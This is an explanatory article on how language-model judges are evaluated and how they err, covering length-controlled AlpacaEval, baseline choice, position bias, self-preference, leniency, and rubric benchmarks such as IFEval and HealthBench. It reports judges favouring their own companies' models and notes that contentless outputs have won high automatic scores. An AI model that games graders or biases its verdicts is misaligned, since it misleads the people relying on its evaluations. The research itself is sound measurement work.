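A judge that detects repetition can still favor wordy answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, had several models answer the AlpacaEval instructions normally, with a request for as much detail as possible, and with a request to be concise. GPT-4 Turbo's normal answers are the baseline, so they score 50% by definition. The model scored 64.3% when asked for more detail and 22.9% when asked to be concise. Adding one sentence to the prompt could therefore change the score by more than most differences between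 leading models.

### The length-controlled win rate

Dubois and colleagues wanted to estimate what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. They modelled the probability that the judge prefers model m to baseline b on instruction x as

$$P(m \text{ beats } b \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\Big(\frac{L_m - L_b}{s}\Big) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

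where σ is the logistic function.

- The model term, θ_m − θ_b, is the general difference in strength between the model and the baseline.
- In the length term, L_m and L_b are the lengths of the two answers, and s is the standard deviation of their difference over the test set. The function tanh levels off, so that a difference of two standard deviations counts as 0.96 and a difference of three as 0.995. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects the verdict for this model.
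- In the instruction term, γ_x reflects how difficult the instruction is for the baseline, and ψ how much each model's results depend on that difficulty.

The researchers estimate γ_x once, from all the models on the leaderboard, and fit the other coefficients for each model separately. Adding a new model therefore doesn't change the other models' scores.

When the two lengths are equal, tanh(0) = 0 and the length term disappears. The length-controlled win rate is the average of what remains over all N instructions:

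$$W_{LC} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_x \sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)$$

Suppose a model is slightly weaker than the baseline, with a model term of −0.4, and φ is 1. On two instructions, its answers are 600 characters longer than the baseline's. Since s is also 600, the length term is tanh(1) = 0.76. The instruction term is +0.5 for the first instruction and −0.5 for the second.

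| | Sum with length | Probability | Sum without length | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction 1 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| Instruction 2 | −0.14 | 0.47 | −0.90 | 0.29 |
| Average | | 58% | | 41% |

The model appears to beat the baseline until the correction removes the effect of its longer answers.

On the real leaderboard, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote answers just over half as long as the baseline's. Its win rate rose from 15.8% to 30.2%, and it gained 20 places. A Mistral model tuned by the company Snorkel wrote answers about 28% longer than the baseline's. Its win rate fell from 34.9% to 30.0%, and it lost eight places.

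The correction also reduced the effect of asking for longer or shorter answers, though unevenly:

| Win rate, % | Concise | Normal | Detailed | Concise, corrected | Normal, corrected | Detailed, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 18.3 | 24.6 | 23.0 | 23.7 | 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |

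The effect almost vanished for Mixtral, but the gap between Claude 2.1's concise and detailed answers shrank only from 15.2 points to 12.1, although it also became smaller relative to the score. Some of the remaining gap may be justified, if Claude's concise answers left out things that users needed.

Dubois and colleagues found that the correlation with Arena's ranking rose from 0.94 to 0.98. With 38 models, the evidence for an improvement was only suggestive (p = 0.07). The correlation is high partly because the models vary widely in ability. Among the 20 strong models that Li and colleagues examined, it was 0.92.

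### What the correction misses

Longer answers often contain more lists, examples and facts, and the formula has no separate terms for these. If a model's longer answers also have more lists, and lists make the judge more likely to choose an answer, then φ includes some of the lists' effect and the correction removes that part. A model that uses lists in answers of ordinary length keeps the advantage they give.

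The same confusion can hide bad answers. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's outputs to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The uncorrected win rate was 3.7%. Because nearly all the losing answers were short, the regression attributed the losses to length, and the corrected win rate was 25.9%. They then added a small penalty on large values of φ, which makes the regression attribute more of the losses to the model. This lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected one.

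Like Arena's style control, the correction can take credit away from an answer whose extra length is useful. For example, if a user asks for seven dinner recipes and the baseline stops after three, a model that gives all seven can lose credit for its longer answer. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that comparing answers as if they were equally long is a simplifying assumption.

Li and colleagues added formatting to the regression used to correct Arena-Hard scores, as LMSYS had done for human votes. When they told Llama 3.1 70B to answer in more detail, its uncorrected score rose from 44.5 to 53.5, and its corrected score fell slightly, from 41.7 to 39.8. Telling it to use more formatting barely changed the uncorrected score (44.9) but lowered the corrected one to 34.9. The formatting may have made up for weaker content, or the correction may have gone too far.

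### The baseline and the judge

On the same 805 instructions, GPT-4 scored 95.3% in the first version of AlpacaEval and 23.6% in the second, before any correction for length. The score fell because the second version compared GPT-4 with GPT-4 Turbo instead of text-davinci-003 and used a different judge.

Even with the same judge, subtracting a fixed number of points can't convert win rates against one baseline into win rates against another. Suppose two systems win 50% and 60% of their comparisons with a baseline of similar strength. In the Bradley-Terry model, their log-odds of winning are 0 and 0.41. Against a baseline that is weaker by 3 in log-odds, these become 3 and 3.41, which correspond to win rates of 95.3% and 96.8%. The gap between the same two systems shrinks from 10 points to 1.5.

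In principle, log-odds can be used to convert win rates from one baseline to another, and Dubois and colleagues used their regression to predict the leaderboard for other baselines. Like Arena's ratings, this conversion assumes that preferences are transitive. Xu and colleagues tested the assumption on groups of three models. GPT-4 Turbo's preferences violated it on 4% of instructions when the models were far apart in quality and on 8.5% when they were close. GPT-3.5's preferences violated it on 21% to 23%. When the judge saw the responses in both orders, averaging over all instructions removed cycles between models, but the sizes of the win rates were still inconsistent enough that the ranking depended on the baseline. Comparing every model with every other raised the correlation with Arena from 0.950 to 0.964.

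Changing only the judge also moves the numbers. Dubois and colleagues scored the same models against GPT-4 Turbo with three judges:

| Judge | Length-controlled win rate of Claude 3 Opus, % | Of Mistral Large | Of GPT-4, June 2023 | Of GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.4 | 32.7 | 30.2 | 19.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3 | 28.2 | 20.5 | 16.7 |
| Mistral Large | 47.5 | 45.5 | 34.3 | 28.9 |

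All three judges put the models in the same order, but a score of 30% from one judge would mean something quite different from the same score from another. Scores reported as AlpacaEval win rates can differ in which judge was used and whether they were corrected for length. AlpacaEval's software has offered GPT-4.1 as a judge since August 2025, according to Klu, and the testing toolkit EvalScope reports AlpacaEval win rates without the length correction.

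The choice of baseline affects how well a test ranks systems, as well as what its numbers mean. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) used each of 22 models in turn as the baseline on the second version of Arena-Hard. They used Kendall's τ to compare each resulting ranking with the ranking from all possible comparisons. Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, τ was 0.96 when the baseline was Gemma 3 27B, a middling model, and 0.82 when it was OpenAI's o3, the strongest model. The weakest models also made poor baselines.

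A prompt helps to rank two systems only if they get different verdicts against the baseline. o3 beat every other model on about 500 of Arena-Hard's 750 prompts, so those prompts did little to rank the others. When differences in the margin of defeat are also counted, a prompt separated an average pair of systems 45% of the time with o3 as the baseline and 61% of the time with o3-mini, the best choice. If one system wins 55% of the prompts that separate it from another, a one-sided test at the 5% level needs 617 such prompts to have 80% power to show that it is better. Getting that many takes about 1,370 prompts in total with o3 as the baseline and about 1,010 with o3-mini, both more than the 750 in Arena-Hard.

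The choice of baseline affected agreement with Arena's human ranking at least as much as the choice of judge. When every model was compared with every other, swapping the best of five judges for the worst lowered τ by 0.18, from 0.51 to 0.33. Swapping the best baseline for the worst lowered it by 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge. Even 0.51 is modest, since it means about a quarter of the model pairs were in a different order from Arena's. In 2024 Li and colleagues reported 0.80 for the first Arena-Hard, though with other models, prompts and judges.

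Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend avoiding an outside baseline where possible. Someone testing a new training method can compare it directly with the old one, and with three systems, comparing every pair takes no more judgments than comparing each system with an outside baseline. To rank more systems, they suggest a baseline of middling strength, which a trial on ten prompts can usually identify. Because "middling" depends on the systems being tested, a fixed baseline will become less useful as models improve.

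## How often model judges are wrong, and in which direction

The reliability of a win rate depends on the judge's verdicts, so researchers test judges by comparing their verdicts with labels they have good reason to trust. This is called meta-evaluation. The labels can come from users' votes, experts, programs that check a requirement, or problems with a known answer.

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the labels. Like agreement between people, it has to be compared with the rate expected by chance. If the right answer is equally likely to be in any position, 60% accuracy gives a kappa of 0.20 when the judge chooses between two answers and 0.47 when it chooses among four.

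Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) compared 21 judges with the human votes from MT-Bench in *Reliability without Validity*. Raw agreement was between 79% and 85%, while kappa was between 0.38 and 0.51. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but chance can't explain all of it, since 85% agreement on two equally common verdicts gives a kappa of 0.70. The rest probably comes from ties, which they left out of the agreement rate but apparently kept in kappa.

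### Single verdicts and whole rankings

A judge can be wrong about many single outputs and still rank systems correctly. Suppose system A gives the better answer on 60% of instructions, and the judge picks the better answer 70% of the time, whichever system wrote it. A's measured win rate is then 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54%. For a true win rate w and a judge with accuracy p, and ignoring ties,

$$w_{\text{measured}} = 0.5 + (2p - 1)(w - 0.5)$$

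Errors of this kind pull win rates towards 50%, but the better system stays ahead as long as p is above 0.5. Over 500 instructions, this judge would put A ahead about 96% of the time.

The errors cancel because they affect both systems at the same rate. Here are two invented judges that each make 30 mistakes in 100 comparisons:

| | Mistakes when A is better (60 pairs) | Mistakes when B is better (40 pairs) | A's measured win rate |
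|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without a bias | 18 | 12 | 54% |
| Judge biased towards B | 24 | 6 | 42% |

Two judges can both be 70% accurate even though one of them ranks the worse system first. This can happen whenever that judge gives higher scores to something the worse system does more often, such as writing longer answers. A larger test set would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

Developers usually care about small differences between strong systems, which are hard to detect even with an unbiased judge. If A is better on 52% of instructions, the unbiased judge would put it ahead in only about 64% of tests with 500 instructions, compared with 81% for a perfect judge. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), which discusses model judges of search results, considers it an open question whether such judges can detect these small differences.

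Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, measured both levels on the same data. Five judges compared the answers in 4,000 Arena battles between nine systems, in both orders, and the researchers set their verdicts against the visitors' votes. Nine systems make 36 pairs, so Kendall's τ converts directly into the number of pairs that a judge ordered differently from the voters:

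| Judge | Agreement with single votes (κ) | Agreement with the human ranking (τ) | Pairs in a different order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 |

The first two judges often disagreed with individual voters but ranked the systems in almost the same order as the voters did. The kappas are low partly because one visitor's vote is a noisy label, and partly because the judges could call a tie while the sample contained no tied votes. Before collecting the results, Han and Kim had predicted a median τ above 0.8, but it was 0.67.

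They also tested whether more verdicts would help, using 23 pairs of systems with a clear human preference. With only 25 verdicts per pair, Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably found the voters' favourite in 22 cases. Human votes needed 50 or more on eight of the pairs, so these two judges were less noisy than people. Opus failed to find the favourite reliably on eight pairs and Luna on 16, even with the largest samples tested, up to 100 verdicts per pair. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain part of its poor result. The voters can also be wrong, so Opus may sometimes have been right to disagree with them.

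Agreement among judges is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement with trusted labels. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), a test of magistrate-level legal tasks, four judges ranked the systems almost identically, with a coefficient of concordance of 0.984 (1 is perfect agreement). *Magis-Bench* takes this as a sign that the judges responded to real differences in quality, but judges with the same biases would also agree. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends checking individual labels as well as the ranking, because rankings can match well even when individual judgments are wrong.

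### Tests with trusted labels

LLMBar, by Zeng and colleagues, contains 419 pairs of outputs, and in each pair only one output follows the instruction. It was a demanding test in 2023, but Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *IF-RewardBench* that current judges score close to the maximum on LLMBar.

*JudgeBench* tests whether judges notice wrong answers. To build it, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times and kept the questions it got right only some of the time. For each question, they paired a right answer with a wrong one. Both answers come from the same model, so the judge can't rely on differences in style. The 350 pairs cover knowledge (154), reasoning (98), mathematics (56) and coding (42).

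Each judge sees every pair in both orders, and a verdict that changes with the order counts as wrong. GPT-4o scored 51% with a simple prompt and 57% with Arena-Hard's prompt. A judge that flipped a coin for each verdict would be right in both orders only 25% of the time, so Tan and colleagues are a little harsh in describing 51% as no better than guessing.

Overall, the models judged pairs about as accurately as they solved the problems themselves. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 64.3% of the pairs correctly and solved 64.6% of the questions. The two scores differed more within individual subjects. On coding, Claude solved 88% of the problems but judged only 64% of the pairs correctly, while on mathematics GPT-4o was better at judging (75%) than at solving (59%). Judges have particular trouble with their own mistakes. Claude's judging score fell to 44.8% when Tan and colleagues built new pairs from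 its own answers.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests judges on 1,865 prompts in six areas, and about 70% of the prompts are unpublished requests from real users. In five areas, the judge must find the one good answer among four. The sixth area has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. There, the judge must rate every right answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring one right answer to another, such as red to green.

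The labels for precise instructions, such as "Answer without the letter u", came from programs, and people checked every mathematics item. For factual accuracy, Malik and colleagues kept an answer when two language models agreed on its label, and then spot-checked examples. The answer key could therefore contain errors that both models made.

The best score in the original study was 84.1%, from a small Skywork reward model (a model trained to score answers). Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5% and Claude Opus 4 scored 76.5%. Precise instructions were the hardest area, where Skywork scored 66.3%, Gemini 61.9% and Claude 41.9%. Finding the one good answer among four is harder than choosing the better of two. If a judge had a 75% chance of preferring the good answer to each bad one, and these chances were independent, it would find the good answer 0.75³ = 42% of the time.

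Judges have since improved a great deal on both tests. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), the open model Kimi K3 scored up to 93.5% on JudgeBench and 94.4% on RewardBench 2.

Model judges have more room for improvement on IF-RewardBench. It has 842 instructions, some with earlier conversation or standing instructions from a developer, and about seven responses to each. One instruction asks for a meaningful sentence of at least eight words that uses no more than ten different letters, followed by a list of those letters. "She sees bees at the tree" uses few enough letters, but it is too short and has no list. "The small cat sleeps on the warm mat", with its letters listed, meets every requirement except the letter limit.

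Wen and colleagues count one response as better than another only if it meets every requirement the other meets and at least one more. If neither response does, they don't rank one above the other. Student annotators or programs marked whether each response met each requirement, and further checks removed doubtful pairs, which left 9,145 known preferences. The judge ranks all the responses to an instruction, and Kendall's τ measures how well its ranking fits the known preferences.

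| Judge | τ when given the list of requirements | τ without the list |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.755 | not tested |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.609 | not reported |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.572 | 0.513 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.519 | 0.456 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.395 | 0.288 |
| Skywork reward model | not applicable | 0.133 |

Without ties, a τ of 0.609 would mean that about 80% of the pairs were in the right order, and 0.755 would mean about 88%. The Skywork model led RewardBench 2 but scored low here, which shows that a good result on one test may be a poor predictor of results on another, even when both include instruction following. The judges also did worse when stronger models had written the responses, probably because those responses contained fewer and subtler failures.

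### One judge, several tests

Norman and colleagues ran their 21 judges on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and the original RewardBench, collecting about 541,000 judgments. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench but fell 14 places on JudgeBench, or 15 according to one of the paper's tables. MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to fifth.

Part of this movement is noise, because the judges are so close together on MT-Bench that a tiny change in kappa can move one of them several places. Their scores are more spread out on JudgeBench, ranging from 0.27 to 0.88. The tests also measure different things, since MT-Bench's labels record which answer people preferred and JudgeBench's record which answer was correct.

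The study also measured repeatability. Norman and colleagues repeated each judgment three to five times at temperature 0, a setting at which a model nearly always picks its most likely next word. They measured position bias separately, by showing every pair in both orders. Without a bias, the first answer would win half the time, and the bias is the distance from that half. The table gives results for six of the judges:

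| Judge | κ on MT-Bench | κ on JudgeBench | Repeatability on MT-Bench | Position bias on MT-Bench | Verdicts that changed with the order on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.977 | 0.038 | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.932 | 0.083 | 11% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.954 | 0.057 | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.988 | 0.125 | 22% |
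| Qwen 3 8B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.992 | 0.192 | 37% |

Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge in the study but also had the strongest position bias, at 0.192, which means that answers in one of the two positions won 69% of the time. A judge can be both repeatable and biased, since one that always chose the first answer would give the same verdict every time it saw the same prompt. Repeating a judgment can therefore reveal random variation but not a mistake that the judge makes every time.

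Norman and colleagues turned off or limited the judges' built-in reasoning wherever they could, so the figures may not hold for judges that reason before judging.

### Position

The order of the answers probably matters most when the judge has no firm basis for choosing. The median share of verdicts that changed with the order rose from about 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench, whose pairs are harder to tell apart. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share fell, perhaps because they could solve most of the JudgeBench problems and so had a firm basis for choosing.

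Zheng and colleagues counted a verdict as a tie if the judge reversed it when the answers swapped places. This removes the advantage of position but doesn't show which answer was better. Under this rule, Qwen 3 8B would leave more than a third of the JudgeBench pairs undecided.

Stronger judges usually have fewer reversals, but newer models aren't always better. GPT-5.4, from March 2026, had a larger position bias (0.083) than GPT-4o, from May 2024 (0.045). Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost none (0.002), while the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash had one of the largest.

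### A judge's own and related models

Swapping the order of the responses can't remove a judge's preference for a certain model's writing, because the text is the same in either position. Google warned in its October 2026 guidance on auditing judges that they may show this preference by giving higher scores to related models (Lagonsin, 2026, *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*).

A judge's bias towards its own answers is hard to measure because those answers may in fact be better. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues) therefore compares the judge's scores with trusted judgments of quality. *Play Favorites* (2025) uses expert ratings of nine models' answers to almost 600 prompts, with the same nine models as judges. It found that some of them favoured their own answers and those of related models, even after allowing for differences in how strict the judges were.

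Han and Kim measured model judges' preferences for particular companies' systems, using human votes as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 gave Anthropic's systems a win rate 10 points higher than the voters did, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave Google's systems a win rate 16 points higher than the voters did. The voters ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh of the nine systems, while Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 both ranked it fourth.

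Bias towards a judge's own model family does not fully explain the pattern. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked Anthropic's systems down by 10 points, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna favoured them by 25. Every judge rated the Mistral and Alibaba systems lower than the voters did. Using a judge from an outside company therefore avoids one conflict of interest, but that judge may still favour some companies' systems over others.

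Model judges' bias towards their own answers has at least two plausible causes. *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, links the bias to a model's ability to recognise its own text. A commenter there gives a simpler explanation, that grading an answer partly means answering the question again, so a model will tend to approve its own earlier mistake.

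Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) show that this second effect can distort the measurements. A judge that can't solve a problem may choose a wrong answer regardless of who wrote it, and when that answer is its own, the error looks like favouritism. They estimate that accounting for this could reduce measurement error by 89.6%.

The bias may also depend on the task. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026), models with different trained characters graded the same stories and showed only a slight preference for stories by models from their own family.

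A stronger judge should make fewer mistakes on questions with a right answer, which removes one source of apparent self-preference, but it may still favour a familiar style. In Han and Kim's study, the larger Anthropic judges favoured their company's systems and the smallest did not.

### Polish over correctness

A wrong step in a proof can be harder to spot than a neat layout, so a judge that can't find the error has to rely mostly on presentation. Training on human preferences may make this worse, since people also tend to forgive errors in confident or well-presented text.

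One way to measure this bias is to change only the presentation of an answer and see whether the verdict changes too. EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* describes such an experiment by researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University. GPT-4o changed its choice in 39.4% of cases when they rewrote answers as comprehensive lists, and the average reversal rate over five features of presentation was 28.6%. Some of these reversals may be reasonable, because a list can make an answer easier to use.

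Blank lines and extra spaces don't change the meaning of a text. Yet in the stress tests by Dev and colleagues, judges had more trouble with such changes than with paraphrases on two of the three benchmarks that included both. Each benchmark had only ten items, so the comparison is weak.

In some cases outputs without any useful content have won high automatic scores.

Order swapping doesn't help here either, but a stronger judge does when answers can be right or wrong. In Norman and colleagues' study, GPT-4o chose the correct answer on 67% of JudgeBench pairs and Claude Opus 4.6 on 96%. These rates are higher than they would be under Tan and colleagues' scoring, because Norman and colleagues don't count a verdict that changes with the order as an error. On MT-Bench, the same two judges agreed with people on 83% and 85% of pairs. Almost all of the improvement was in finding errors, so it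 barely raised agreement with human preferences.

This may also be why Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 agreed less with Arena's voters than Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did. Han and Kim suggest that larger models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation, but they didn't test this.

### Leniency

Judges tend to miss violations when they check requirements one at a time. Wen and colleagues measured this with F1 scores. For violations, F1 combines the share of real violations that the judge flagged with the share of its flags that were right. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that finds no violations scores 0.

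| Judge | F1 for requirements met | F1 for violations |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.85 | 0.28 |

The scores in the first column look good for every judge because the responses met 74.6% of the requirements. A judge that marked every requirement as met would score about 0.85 there, the same as Qwen 3 8B. Wen and colleagues averaged the F1 scores over instructions. If the scores had instead come from one pool of requirements, Qwen would have flagged about 10 in every 100 requirements as violated and Gemini 3 Pro about 19, when about 25 were violated.

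This is probably because a judge has to find a specific fault to report one, but can pass a response without finding anything. Wen and colleagues' judges did best on numerical and formatting requirements, which have fairly explicit standards. They did worse on style and on whether a response suited the situation.

Lenient judging raises scores and brings them closer together. Suppose a judge catches 60% of violations and never flags a requirement that a system has met. Systems that meet 70% and 80% of their requirements will score 82% and 88%, so a ten-point gap shrinks to six.

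A stronger judge reduces the problem, as the table shows. Order swapping is irrelevant when the judge sees one response at a time. Some judges err in the other direction. Dev and colleagues edited records of AI agents at work to either satisfy or break a rubric. Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 14 of the 16 faulty records correctly but only 12 of the 16 satisfactory ones, so it was more likely to reject good work than to accept faulty work. Claude Opus 4.5 classified 15 of the satisfactory records correctly but only 11 of the faulty ones.

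Testers can miss a judge's leniency if they check only its correlation with human grades, because a judge that grades every answer one point higher than people do still has a perfect correlation with them. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) therefore tested 54 judges in two ways. Of these, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80, and only 27 of those also passed a test based on kappa, which measures whether the grades themselves match.

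## Checklists, rubrics, reference answers and code checks

Researchers can trace a judge's mistakes more easily if they ask narrow questions, such as whether an answer has fewer than 100 words or gives the right year, instead of asking whether the answer is good. A program can count the words, but a person or a model judge has to check most other requirements.

### IFEval and its four scores

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, which checks responses only with code. It has 541 prompts, each with one to three requirements from 25 types. For example, a response may have to contain at least 400 words, mention a keyword three times or avoid commas.

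Even simple checks can give wrong results. If a prompt asks for an email ending in "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that line in bold, the added asterisks can stop a program from finding the exact phrase. IFEval therefore reports both strict accuracy, which checks only the response as written, and loose accuracy, which also checks seven edited versions. These remove the asterisks, the first line (often "Sure, here it is:"), the last line, or some combination of them, and the response is accepted if any version passes. Loose checking can also accept a response that breaks the instruction. For example, a response that is ten words too long may pass once its first line is removed.

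Each kind of accuracy also has two levels. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of all requirements that the model met. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts on which it met every requirement. If a model meets each requirement with probability p, independently of the others, it satisfies a whole prompt with k requirements with probability

$$P(\text{all } k \text{ met}) = p^k$$

If 90% of responses meet each requirement and failures are independent, 0.9³ = 73% of responses meet all the requirements when there are three, and 35% do when there are ten. Without independence, the share meeting all three could range from 70%, if no response failed more than one, to 90%, if the same responses failed all three.

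Zhou and colleagues' first results show how far the four scores can differ:

| | Prompt-level, strict | Prompt-level, loose | Instruction-level, strict | Instruction-level, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76.9% | 79.3% | 83.6% | 85.4% |
| PaLM 2 S | 43.1% | 47.0% | 55.8% | 59.1% |

For PaLM 2 S, a small Google model, an "IFEval score" could mean 43% or 59%.

IFEval can now barely separate good models. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) noted that models with as few as two billion parameters were already scoring above 80%. Researchers still use it to study the effects of training and prompting, and *When Thinking Fails* (2025) uses it to examine cases where reasoning makes instruction following worse.

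### Unfamiliar and crowded instructions

Pyatkin and colleagues suspected that models had learned IFEval's 25 types of requirement instead of learning to follow instructions in general. Their test, IFBench, has 300 prompts with 58 new types, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored below 50%. Overfitting to IFEval probably explains part of the drop from IFEval scores, but Pyatkin and colleagues also deliberately chose difficult requirements.

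Later tests put many more requirements into one task. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) had models draft documents from an outline with up to 80 requirements, each usually applying to only one section. For example, one section of an article on ice hockey had to be in German, use the word "tournament" at least three times and cover the origins of the world championships. Programs checked the language and the word count, and a model judge checked the content.

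GPT-5.5 scored 0.96 out of 1 on these outlined documents but 0.71 on tasks whose requirements applied to the whole response, even though those tasks had far fewer requirements. The open model Kimi K3 scored 0.95 and 0.84. The tiny GPT-5 nano scored 0.59 on the outlined documents but, surprisingly, matched GPT-5.5 on the whole-response tasks. Conflicting requirements may partly explain this, because no step in building the tasks checks all of a task's requirements against each other.

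### Requirements that need a judge

*Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2024) introduces ComplexBench, a set of 1,150 instructions with more than 5,300 yes-or-no questions for scoring the responses. Because model judges are bad at counting, programs answer the questions about matters such as length and keywords. A model judge answers the open-ended questions, since these can involve qualities such as tone that programs can't assess.

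Many of the instructions contain conditions or sequences of steps, so one requirement can depend on another. Suppose an instruction says, "Describe the *Mona Lisa*. If the painting shows an animal, write in English. Otherwise write in Chinese, use three bullet points and end with the year." The painting shows no animal, but a model describes it in English, using three bullet points and ending with the year. The response meets three of the four requirements, so a simple average would be 75%. But the bullet points and the year were required only as part of the Chinese response. As *When Thinking Fails* explains, ComplexBench fails every requirement that depends on a failed one, so the score is 25%.

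HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, scores answers to health questions against a weighted rubric that physicians wrote. Each criterion carries points, positive for content that should appear and negative for content that shouldn't. With w as the points for criterion k, and m equal to 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not, the score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, m_k}{\sum_{k:\,w_k > 0} w_k}$$

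*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench's criteria to grade 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with search results. The typical overview had 12 criteria. Physicians had tailored 85% of all the criteria to individual conversations, and 30% described content to avoid.

### One response, three scores

Suppose someone asks a model: "Email my landlord, Mr Hall, about the heating. It has been off since Monday and we have a baby. Use at most 60 words, include the word 'boiler' and don't use commas."

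The model writes: "Dear Mr Hall. I hope you are having a wonderful week! The flat has been rather chilly lately and I wonder if the boiler might be feeling its age. I would be so grateful if you could look into it whenever suits you. Thank you for being such a kind landlord! Warm wishes from Priya"

A competing model outputs: "Mr Hall. The heating has been off since Monday and we have a baby. Fix the boiler today or I will stop paying rent."

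Both emails pass all three code checks. An invented rubric scores them like this:

| Criterion | Points | Priya's friendly email | The rival's email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says the heating has been off since Monday | 4 | No | Yes |
| Mentions the baby | 3 | No | Yes |
| Asks Mr Hall to act | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Has a polite tone | 2 | Yes | No |
| Suggests that the repair can wait | −2 | Yes | No |
| Score | | 3 of 12 (25%) | 10 of 12 (83%) |

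Suppose 100 readers choose between the emails, and 60 prefer the friendly one because the threat puts them off. The friendly email then scores 100% on the code checks, 25% on the rubric and 60% with the readers. The two emails tie on the code checks, the rival wins on the rubric, and the friendly email wins with the readers.

### How accurate the graders are

Experts often disagree about individual criteria. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 criteria (kappa 0.51). Their scores for the same case differed by an average of 0.235, out of a maximum of 1. One physician's score for one answer is therefore a rough measure, though an average over many cases will be steadier.

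Model graders agree with physicians fairly closely, though not quite as well as physicians agree with each other. On 52 cases from the English HealthBench, the graders in *JHealthBench-L* had an F1 of about 0.67 against physicians (averaged over "met" and "not met"), while the physicians had 0.73 against each other. But model graders tend to make the same mistakes. When one judge in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) was wrong about a HealthBench criterion, three others gave the same wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, compared with 27.5% if their errors had been independent.

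*RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 3,486 decisions about single criteria. Four model judges first checked whole lists of criteria, and the researchers kept only the criteria they disagreed on. The same judges then checked each of these separately, and the ones they now agreed on became the easy set. For the rest, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 reviewed the judges' reasons, and the criteria on which these two models agreed became the hard set.

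The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on criteria that responses met and its accuracy on criteria they didn't meet. Guessing would give 50%.

| Judge | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | not reported | 84.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | not reported | 83.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | not reported | 72.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9% | 63.9% |
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 56.0% |
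| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not reported | 55.7% |

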